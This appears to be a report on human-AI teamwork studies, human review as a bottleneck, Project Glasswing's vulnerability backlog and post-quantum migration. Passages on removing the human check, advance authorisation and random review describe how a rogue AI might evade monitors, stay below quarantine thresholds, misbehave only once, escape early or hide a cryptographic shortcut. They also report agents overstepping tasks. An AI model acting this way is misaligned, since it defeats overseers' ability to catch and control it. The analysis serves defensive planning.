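Most of the AI systems in these experiments were simple by today's standards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) warns that the results mainly describe classifiers, which sort items into categories, and may not apply to current models. The loss may also have been shrinking, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss.

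### Fifty physicians and GPT-4

A trial with a much stronger model gave an equally discouraging result. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 American physicians in late 2023 and gave each an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half the physicians could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as well as their usual reference sources, while the other half had only those sources. Graders scored the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis, without knowing which group a physician was in.

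Physicians' median diagnostic score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians using GPT-4 took slightly less time per case, but this could also be chance. On these cases, a hospital that had bought GPT-4 on the day of its release would have gained little or nothing in diagnostic quality. However, the confidence interval includes a benefit of up to eight percentage points, about half the gap between unaided physicians and GPT-4 alone.

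The researchers had refined the model's instructions over several attempts. The physicians didn't have these instructions, and more than half of them used such models less than once a month or never. Clinicians had also selected and summarised the facts of each case, which is a large part of a doctor's work. So although the physicians failed to get the model's full ability out of it, the trial doesn't show that GPT-4 could have replaced them.

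In a companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage a patient's care, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. Similar physicians using the same model through the same chat window therefore did better at one part of their job but not clearly better at another.

### Whether stronger models changed the pattern

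The pattern has mostly held. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their work in October for generative AI only, with almost entirely new studies. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. But they scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. If scores follow a bell curve, the average result for people with AI was worse than about 64% of the results from whichever did better alone.

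The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Removing outliers reduces the loss to 0.20, about what the researchers found in 2024. They also accepted only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review is slow, so few of the experiments can have used models close to those of late 2026. If the 2024 result still applies, stronger models should make synergy rarer, because people will less often outperform the AI.

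In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who decided how much stock to order with advice from a language model and a conventional optimisation program did about 10% better than either people with only the program or the model with the program. But in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which compared forecasts of which new ventures would succeed, averaging the best human expert's predictions with those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did not improve on the model alone. The experts and the model never discussed their forecasts, though, and discussion might have helped.

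*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports more encouraging results. People who could talk to an AI while they solved problems improved by 16 to 24 percentage points. The paper calls this "synergy", but its baseline is people working alone, so the figure measures augmentation. People improved even on problems that the AI could not solve alone, which is hard to explain if they were simply copying its answers.

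Most of these experiments tested individuals, while institutions act through teams. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a field experiment at Procter & Gamble in which teams with AI did best. It also cites research by Schmutz and colleagues showing that adding AI to a team often reduces communication and trust. A security team using AI might therefore find more flaws but take longer to agree on what to do about them.

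### How long human partners helped in chess

Chess shows what can happen as AI improves. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the next year Kasparov promoted a form of the game in which both players could consult computers. In a 2005 online tournament, people with computers did better than the strongest computers alone. The winners were two American amateurs with three ordinary PCs, who were very good at choosing which program to follow when the programs gave different moves.

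The advantage lasted perhaps 10 to 15 years after Deep Blue's victory, though no single match ended it. Early programs misjudged some kinds of position in ways a good player could recognise. Later programs made so few of these mistakes that a person who overruled a program was nearly always wrong.

Human partners may stay useful for longer in work such as running a hospital than they did in chess, which has fixed rules and a clear winner. But they may stay useful for a much shorter time, because general AI models now improve faster than chess programs did.

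### Ignoring good advice and accepting bad advice

People can fail in two opposite ways when they work with an AI. They may ignore good advice, which researchers call underreliance, or accept bad advice, which they call overreliance. Suppose the AI is right in a share a of cases. The person spoils a share r of its right answers and corrects a share c of its wrong ones. The accuracy of the combination is then

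a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × c

The person improves on the AI only if they correct more of its answers than they spoil, that is, if (1 − a) × c > a × r. In the bird experiment, the AI was wrong 27% of the time and people raised its accuracy by 17 points, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes.

As an AI improves, a person checking its answers must make fewer errors to be of any help. If the AI is right 73% of the time, somebody who catches half of its mistakes can spoil up to 18% of its right answers and still improve the overall result. That limit falls to under 6% when the AI is right 90% of the time, and to about 0.5% at 99%. Roughly the same thing happened to human partners in chess as the programs improved.

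The physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial seem to have lost most by failing to get good advice from the model or failing to use it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests possible reasons. For example, the physicians may have asked the model poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. The review notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

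Accepting bad advice is the greater danger if the adviser might be working against the institution. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* also analysed a second dataset, in which people received the AI's advice but could not discuss it, and gained nothing when the AI was wrong. This suggests that letting people question an AI may protect them better than only showing them its recommendation. But the two datasets differed in other ways, so the conversation may not explain the whole difference in results.

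Explanations have had mixed effects. In the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's reasons or confidence level made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people improved more over working alone when the AI explained itself, though other features of those experiments could be responsible. Neither result separates the two errors, rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice. A persuasive explanation might lead people to accept more of both kinds of advice, which could leave average performance unchanged.

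There is less evidence on training. Goh and colleagues suggested teaching clinicians to write better instructions for the model, but did not test this. Among physicians who already used such models more than once a month, those given GPT-4 scored five points higher than those without it. Physicians who used them less often showed no gain. These groups were small, and the difference could be due to chance. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* finds that skill at working with an AI is distinct from skill at solving problems alone. An institution might therefore gain by choosing different people to work with its AI, as well as by training the ones it has.

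### Why checking limits speed

Human checking also limits how much faster an institution can work. Suppose that people still have to do a share s of the original working time themselves, and AI does the rest k times as fast. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

However large k becomes, this can never exceed 1/s. Computer scientists know the rule as Amdahl's law.

| Share of the original time still done by people | Rest done 10 times as fast | Rest done 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
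|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If people still spend 10% of a job's original time checking the AI's work, replacing an AI that is 10 times as fast as a person with one that is 100 times as fast makes the whole job less than twice as fast. The institution would do better to shorten the checking.

Suppose a bank needs ten hours to trace an intruder and shut it out, and a manager spends one of those hours reviewing the plan. Even if an AI did the other nine hours of work instantly, the bank would still need an hour, and longer if the manager were asleep when the plan arrived. Hiring more managers would let the bank review more plans at once, but it wouldn't make any one review shorter. This delay is part of what Grace conceded when she said agents would have an advantage in fast-moving situations.

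Google DeepMind is a useful example because few institutions have better models or more people who know how to use them. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of the whole AI research and development process. Some components were becoming automated, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's October article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

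The value of s could have been well below 88%, since a person might spend only a few minutes on a change that used to take a day. Suppose all changes once took equally long. If people still spent a tenth of the old time on 88% of them, s would be 8.8% and coding could go up to 11 times as fast. If they spent half the old time, s would be 44% and the limit would be 2.3 times. Coding is also just one part of research, so the limit for research as a whole could be lower.

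Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression a month later, in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The lab had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. AI may have helped a great deal with particular steps without much shortening the whole process, or the situation may have changed between the report and the interview. Kavukcuoglu also said that people would keep oversight of the process, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). If they do, its speed will still be limited to some extent.

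### What an institution gives up by removing the check

An institution can avoid the limit by letting its AI act without a person's approval, but it then gives up the check that made the AI a tool. If the AI has hidden aims, or an intruder has taken control of it, no person reviews its decision before it takes effect on the bank's servers. But if the institution keeps the check, a rogue AI that needs nobody's approval can act while the institution is still deciding.

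The experiments measured ordinary mistakes, and for those they seem to support removing the person, at least where the AI is more accurate alone. A reviewer who blocks a few good actions each week makes the average result slightly worse, but is still worth having if they would stop the one action that would hand the network to an attacker. They might not stop it, because people who didn't improve the result when an AI made an unintentional mistake might do no better against an AI that was trying to mislead them.

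A human check can also become a formality. If an analyst has ten seconds to approve each of several hundred actions, the check slows the institution down and gives it little protection. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that people and AI need explicit rules for working together and that the goal is more than keeping a human "ceremonially 'in the loop'". It also warns that a person and an AI relying on the same data may make the same mistakes, in which case the second opinion adds little.

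One partial answer is for people to authorise particular actions in advance. A hospital's managers could decide before any attack that software may disconnect any laptop that starts copying patient records at night. The software can then act without waiting for a meeting, and the managers have still made the decision, with more time to think than they would have during an attack. NVIDIA, the chip company, launched a product of this kind in September 2026. According to *Google's 77.9% Agent Win vs. NVIDIA's Safety Push* (Cross, 2026), it can quarantine a rogue agent in milliseconds, using software and hardware outside the agent's own system, which should make the product harder for the agent to switch off. That time doesn't include recognising that the agent has gone rogue, which has to happen first.

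Rogue agents are hard to recognise because most suspicious behaviour has an innocent cause. Google DeepMind (2026) analysed a million coding-agent tasks and found that most of the events its monitoring flagged came from misunderstandings or from agents going too far to finish the task. The lab used these findings to build a live monitor for one of its agents, so that it could respond immediately to problems such as accidental data deletion. An institution that quarantined every flagged agent would mostly be stopping harmless ones. It could tolerate this for an office assistant that someone can restart in a minute, but hardly for a system that controls ventilators.

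Advance authorisation therefore works best for actions that are easy to undo and do little harm if taken by mistake, such as disconnecting a laptop but not wiping its disk. The rules also have to anticipate the attack, and a rogue AI that knew them could stay just below the threshold or deliberately trigger them so that the hospital disconnected its own computers.

For other reversible actions, people can let the AI act first and review a random sample afterwards. Reviewing one action in ten takes a tenth of the time needed to review them all, and no action is delayed. But reviewers have a 10% chance of catching any single bad action, and the AI would have to take about 22 bad actions before the chance of catching at least one reached 90%. Random checks could expose an assistant that regularly leaks documents, but they would do little against one that needs to misbehave only once.

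Institutions can also divide the work differently. In most of the early experiments, the AI made a complete decision and the person then made it again. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people working with AI did better when the person and the AI handled separate parts of the task, though they have not shown that the division caused the improvement. A security team could let its AI search the logs and propose a response, while people decided only whether to shut down a service that patients depend on. That would lower s, but people would then rely on the AI to identify the services at stake.

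## Project Glasswing and the backlog of unpatched software flaws

Human checking became a large-scale bottleneck in software security in 2026. AI models had become very good at finding flaws in code, but people still had to confirm each flaw, write a patch and install it. On 7 April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that was not yet available to the public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other developers to produce similar models soon, and wanted the owners of important software to find and fix flaws in it first.

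The partners had almost no adoption lag because they got the model before it went on sale. But it still mattered how quickly they and everyone who used their software responded.

### Who got the model

About 50 organisations took part at first. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026). Starting with large suppliers made sense because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in its own code, every customer who installs the update gets the fix.

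This first group included few organisations from power, water or health care. In June 2026, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including some from those industries. Each had to meet security requirements before it got access. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the best available tools, so the project was still reaching a tiny fraction of them.

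Access widened again on 21 August, when Anthropic put a successor, Mythos 5, into its code-scanning product and announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)). The product's customers received the model's findings but could not use the model directly (The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026)). A small water company that runs other people's software would gain little from a code scanner, because it has to wait for its suppliers to release patches and then install them.

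### One flaw from discovery to installation

wolfSSL is an open-source library, meaning that anyone can read and reuse its code, and billions of devices rely on it for secure connections. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that could have let a criminal's website pass for a bank's. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, uses this flaw as an example.

Such a flaw starts as a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude has produced and nobody has yet checked. Normally, one of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem and judges how serious it is. If the flaw is real and has no fix yet, the project's maintainers get a detailed report. The maintainers, who look after the code and are often volunteers, decide whether they agree, write a patch and release a new version.

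The wolfSSL maintainers had released a fix by the May report. But a device stays vulnerable until its manufacturer includes the corrected library in an update and somebody installs that update. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release the fix, and has no figures for how many users have installed it.

AI has helped most with finding bugs. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding them more than ten times as fast as before. Many partners also use Mythos to write patches, and Anthropic tries to include a patch with each bug report. A maintainer still has to check that the patch works and doesn't break anything else, and people still have to release and install it.

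### Why reports in May gave two numbers of patches

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, mostly in their own software. Anthropic gave no total for how many they had fixed, but it did publish detailed figures for its own separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

News reports on that effort gave the number of patches as either 97 or 75. Both are correct, because the lower number counts only patches for high or critical flaws. According to a copy of Anthropic's 22 May dashboard text on the security mailing list Openwall (2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of them. Of the 530 flaws rated high or critical, they had patched 75. Maintainers had therefore patched about 14% of the serious flaws and 2% of the others, which is a reasonable priority given their limited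 time.

The total in May may have been low partly because of timing. By convention, whoever finds a flaw gives the maintainers 90 days before publishing it, and Anthropic said it was still early in that period. It also suspected that it was undercounting patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, though this presumably excludes those not yet patched. Anthropic also admitted that it was adding work to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem", and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

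By November, all 1,596 early reports were more than five months old, so their newness no longer explained the shortage of patches. Maintainers had released 629 patches for all reports, early and late. Even if each patch fixed an early report, 967 early reports would have had no known patch. Some of those were probably false alarms or duplicates. But Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) confirms that serious flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without publication, and it gives their maintainers another 30 days.

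### How fast the backlog is growing

The backlog is the number of reported flaws that have no known patch. If B₀ is the backlog at the start, a is the number of new reports per month and f is the number of fixes per month, then after t months the backlog is

B = B₀ + (a − f) × t

The May figures and the dashboard of 2 November, published by Anthropic (2026), are 164 days apart, or about 5.4 months:

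| | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | +2,770 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +648 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | +99 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | +549 |

Anthropic sent about 6.6 new reports for every patch that maintainers released. If it stopped reporting, maintainers would need about 45 months to clear the backlog at this rate. However, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches in early September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*), so the patch rate rose from about 90 a month over the summer to about 115 in the autumn.

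Many of these reports may not describe real flaws, because Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 directly to maintainers without an outside check. The other 1,862 came from the security firms, which had confirmed them. Even if all 629 patches fixed confirmed flaws, more than 1,200 confirmed flaws would still have no known patch, although maintainers may have decided that some were not worth fixing.

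Candidate flaws also wait in a queue before they are reported. The firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and found 6,009 valid, over 4,000 more than they had reported. Some of the difference may be duplicates, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them. Hiring more reviewers would shorten this queue but add to the maintainers' backlog.

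In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which sends AI-generated bug reports to open-source projects that sign up, with no human review first (Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). This saves reviewers time, but maintainers can waste time on invalid reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

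A growing backlog does not mean that software is getting less secure, because the flaws existed before Claude found them and each patch removes one. The danger is that other people's models can increasingly find the same flaws before they are patched.

### Doubts about the data

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) was glad that the project was finding flaws but thought it strange that almost none had a patch. He sensed "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details.

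Separating recent reports from old ones, and serious flaws from minor ones, partly resolves the puzzle about patches. The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Anthropic has a good reason not to describe flaws that attackers could still use, but its silence prevents outsiders from checking most of its claims. As a partial solution, it keeps a public ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. When it publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. Until then, the fingerprint proves only that Anthropic had written something down, and the ledger had only 7,349 entries in November.

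Claude's severity ratings may also be too high. Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, looked at the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. The outside firms confirmed a high or critical rating for 62% of the flaws that Claude had put in those categories. If the partners relied on Claude's ratings, their total of 10,000 serious flaws could be closer to 6,000, which would still be a very large number for about six weeks of work.

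VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, counting just 15 new fixes between 8 September and 2 November against nearly 12,000 new findings. But it takes this count from Anthropic's ledger, which marked only 217 findings as fixed when the dashboard showed 629 patches. By the dashboard's figures, maintainers released about 208 patches in those weeks. The dashboard is probably more accurate, because Anthropic updates the ledger only in occasional batches. VulnCheck's own research supports this: it found 442 officially catalogued flaws that credit Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Anthropic should still be able to publish matching counts, given that it asks for trust.

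VulnCheck also doubts that the flaws were very dangerous, since attackers had used only 2 of the 442. That is weak evidence, because attackers use few flaws of any kind, and they would have had less opportunity to use these if the project had succeeded and defenders had patched them first.

In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked VulnCheck's criticism against the dashboard and found it only partly justified. Cornelißen also pointed out a larger gap in the evidence, which is that outsiders can measure only the open-source work. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and quietly fixes it, the fix appears in neither the dashboard nor the ledger.

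### Why companies fixed their own code faster

Companies seem to have been much faster than the open-source projects, judging by what they have chosen to reveal. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox is also open source, so open code does not explain why the other projects were slower. Mozilla has paid engineers who know the browser well and can release a new version when they need to.

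Other suppliers reported similar changes. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. By late November, Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), though these could range from serious flaws to bad settings.

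In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, Claude Opus 4.7 helped customers patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 700 a week. Open-source maintainers patched about 23 a week of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic attributes the gap to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and have to go through the disclosure process. The flaws may also have differed in severity, but companies with an older model and control of their own code probably still fixed more than volunteers with reports from a stronger one.

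Institutions therefore can't judge their safety by how good their suppliers' AI is. A bank might fix its own payment software in a day and still depend on a library that two people maintain in their spare time. Paying those two people, or lending them an engineer, might protect the bank more than buying a better scanner.

### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic was barely ahead of its closest competitor. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability the institute had ever seen, both in April. OpenAI could at least monitor its users and cut them off. The date a comparable open-weight model would appear mattered more to defenders, because nobody can withdraw such a model or reliably stop people from misusing it.

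In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. AISI's tests in July suggested a shorter wait, because the best open-weight models performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warned that these results did not predict whether open-weight models would soon match the April jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July, was still well below the newest models.

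GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came much closer. In one comparison, it produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, in *GLM-5.3*). Z.ai announced the model in mid-August and held back the weights for two weeks of safety checks, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, concluded in September that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

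The head start over people using open-weight models therefore lasted a little under five months. Defenders kept some advantage after that because the leading models had also improved. GLM-5.3 scored 54% on a test of building attacks, compared with 78% for Mythos 5, and in October the security firm Irregular found that it still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

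Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in five months, but most open-source projects needed longer and had released only 421 patches for Anthropic's findings by early September. The organisations that joined the project in June had three months at most. The head start did not protect users who hadn't installed a patch by then.

Attackers can act on a newly published flaw much faster than this. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says in a note written with AI assistance that attackers exploit 28.3% of flaws within 24 hours of disclosure. This must refer only to flaws that attackers exploit at some point, since they never exploit the great majority. If this rough figure is right, a hospital that takes two weeks to test and install each patch will be too late for over a quarter of the flaws that attackers use.

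So far there is little sign of a wave of attacks. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted in early October that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. This is mildly reassuring, but a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

Anthropic has responded by shortening its deadlines. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it will normally publish serious ones after 30 days instead of 90, and others after 45. It argues that the old period was based on the assumption that nobody else would find the same flaw in the meantime, and that it now sees this happen more often. The ledger gives this some support, since it listed 2 duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November, and in 18 cases maintainers had fixed a flaw before Anthropic told them about it.

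A shorter deadline may push some maintainers to prioritize security fixes, but it doesn't increase the number of hours they can work. If a project misses the deadline and the flaw is published, users learn that they are at risk, but attackers also learn where to look. Anthropic will negotiate more time for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems, and offers maintainers free tools. Whether the policy makes people safer depends largely on whether that help raises the number of patches well above 115 a month.

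A rogue AI might not give defenders any head start. Glasswing gave them five months because others needed that long to build a similar model, but a rogue AI could be a copy of the newest model. Anthropic had Mythos Preview before its partners did, and if the model had escaped during those weeks, it could have searched for flaws before any partner had begun. Defenders could have relied only on patches already installed and on precautions that don't depend on finding a particular flaw, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login.

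## Replacing weakened cryptography

Many of the flaws that Project Glasswing found still have no fix. Public-key cryptography, which protects most of what people send over the internet, has by contrast had a replacement since August 2024, when NIST published its first three post-quantum standards. Most of the remaining delay is therefore adoption lag.

Public-key cryptography lets two computers communicate securely even if they have never shared a secret. In key establishment, a customer's browser and a bank's website agree on a secret key over an open connection, which they use to encrypt everything else. Digital signatures let the bank prove that its website is genuine and let a phone's manufacturer prove the same of an update. An attacker who broke key establishment could read the bank's traffic. An attacker who could forge signatures could impersonate the bank or send out malicious updates,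 which might be more useful to a rogue AI than reading other people's messages.

Until recently, nearly all systems used RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography for both purposes. Their security depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time but that a large enough quantum computer could. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), the White House budget office's instructions to civilian agencies, states that no such computer is known to exist but that one may appear in the coming decade.

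The new standards depend on different problems. ML-KEM, for key establishment, and ML-DSA, for signatures, both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA, a second signature scheme, is slower and has much larger signatures, but it doesn't use lattices, so it could serve as a fallback if somebody broke the lattice-based schemes.

### Deadlines from 2027 to 2035

The main American deadlines come from a White House executive order of 22 June, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), and from instructions Vought issued two days later. Military and intelligence systems have separate rules. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set its own timetable in 2025.

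| Systems | Deadline |
|---|---|
| New purchases for US national security systems | From 1 January 2027 |
| Most important US civilian systems, key establishment | End of 2030 |
| Most important US civilian systems, signatures | End of 2031 |
| Other US civilian systems | 2035 |
| Highest-priority British systems | End of 2030 |
| Other British systems | 2035 |

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that the order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, but the change applies only to the most important systems. An ordinary agency database could still be using the old cryptography in 2034.

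### Why the web changed first

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists on 3 December that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum encryption (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The standards were then less than two and a half years old. A few companies make most of the browsers and run many of the servers, and they can update both without asking anyone. The figure probably covers only key establishment, because websites have been much slower to change their signatures.

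Civilian agencies in the United States are mostly still listing where they use the old algorithms. Vought's schedule gives them 2026 and 2027 to plan and complete that list, and most of the early migrations come after that. The instructions took about a year to issue after a draft leaked in July 2025, according to Washington Technology's *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* (2026). Even NIST, which wrote the standards, has until the end of 2027 to finish a pilot on some of its own systems.

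Embedded devices, such as electricity meters and pump controllers, are likely to be the slowest to migrate. Many have little memory, and an ML-DSA signature takes up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. Some also have the old signature check built permanently into a chip, so they could never recognise an update signed in the new way and would have to be replaced. The National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

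Earlier migrations took a long time. SHA-1 is a hash function, which reduces a file to a short fingerprint that a digital signature covers. In 2005 cryptographers showed that finding two files with the same fingerprint was much easier than SHA-1's designers had intended, which would let a forger swap one file for the other. A stronger family, SHA-2, had been available since 2002. But the main browsers accepted website certificates based on SHA-1 for another 12 years, until 2017, and NIST has given federal agencies until the end of 2030, about 25 years after the finding, to remove it completely. The US adopted the AES cipher in 2001 but let agencies encrypt with its predecessor, triple DES, until the end of 2023.

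Past migrations away from weakened cryptography may have taken longer than they had to. For years the attack on SHA-1 was too expensive for anyone to carry out, so few people hurried to replace it. After browser makers set firm deadlines in 2013 and 2014, the web took only about three more years to move off it.

### Secrets that outlast the cipher

An institution with old cryptography doesn't fall steadily behind, as one with old AI does. An old cipher works as well as a new one until someone can break it, so the danger depends on dates. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, put this as an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years that migration will take, and z the number of years until the cipher fails. An attacker will be able to read some of the data too soon if

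x + y > z

How long messages must stay secret matters because an attacker can record them in encrypted form now and decrypt them later. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already doing this.

Suppose a grid operator sends maintenance plans that must stay secret for five years, and it will finish migrating in four years, at the end of 2030. If the old cipher lasts another ten years, the operator is safe, because the last plan it sends under that cipher stops being sensitive after nine years (4 + 5).

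If the cipher fails in seven years, x + y exceeds z by two, and an attacker who has recorded everything can read two years' worth of plans, those from the second half of the migration, while they still matter. If the cipher fails in three years, the excess is six, and the attacker gets every plan from the four years of migration and the two years before it. In general, the operator loses x + y − z years' worth of messages.

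| Cipher fails in | Loss if migration takes four years | Loss if migration takes one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | None | None |
| 7 years | 2 years of messages | None |
| 3 years | 6 years of messages | 3 years of messages |

The last row shows that when x alone is greater than z, the operator cannot protect some of the messages an attacker has already recorded, however fast it migrates.

Signatures are different because a forger gains little from old ones. For them x is roughly zero, so they are at risk only if migration takes longer than the old scheme stays secure. This may be why the executive order allows an extra year for signatures. But a meter that can't accept a new signature scheme and stays in service for 15 years has a migration time, y, of 15 years.

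People usually estimate z by guessing when a large quantum computer will arrive. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, thinks AI could force the switch to new cryptography instead (Nolan, 2026, *‘This isn’t over’*). AI would make z harder to estimate, because progress on quantum computers is visible, but a mathematical shortcut might be found at any time. A rogue AI that found one would have good reason to hide it, so institutions might keep planning around a z that had already passed.

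### The attack on HAWK

A result from the summer gives some idea of how quickly AI can find such shortcuts. HAWK, a candidate for a further US standard for post-quantum signatures, was one of nine candidates that NIST advanced to a third round on 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). Anthropic had an attack on it by June.

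Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found the attack on HAWK in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The one researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas. Earlier work had shown that an attack would be possible if anyone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice, and Mythos found one.

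For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. If each step took a billionth of a second, the attack would take under five minutes instead of 585 years. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long for the same security, which removed much of its appeal.

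Anthropic published the attack on HAWK on 28 July. A cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the announcement, according to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026). The designers had known about the attack since June, so they had already had weeks to consider it. Withdrawal was also easy because nobody had deployed HAWK. If the flaw had been found after ten years of use, the designers could have responded just as fast, but every user would then have had to migrate to another scheme.

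Checking an attack can take much longer than it did for HAWK, where anyone could run the attack and see it work. Mythos also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, with 7 of its 10 rounds. It found the method in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world is already changing its algorithms and can still drop the weak ones. The exception he makes is if AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on.

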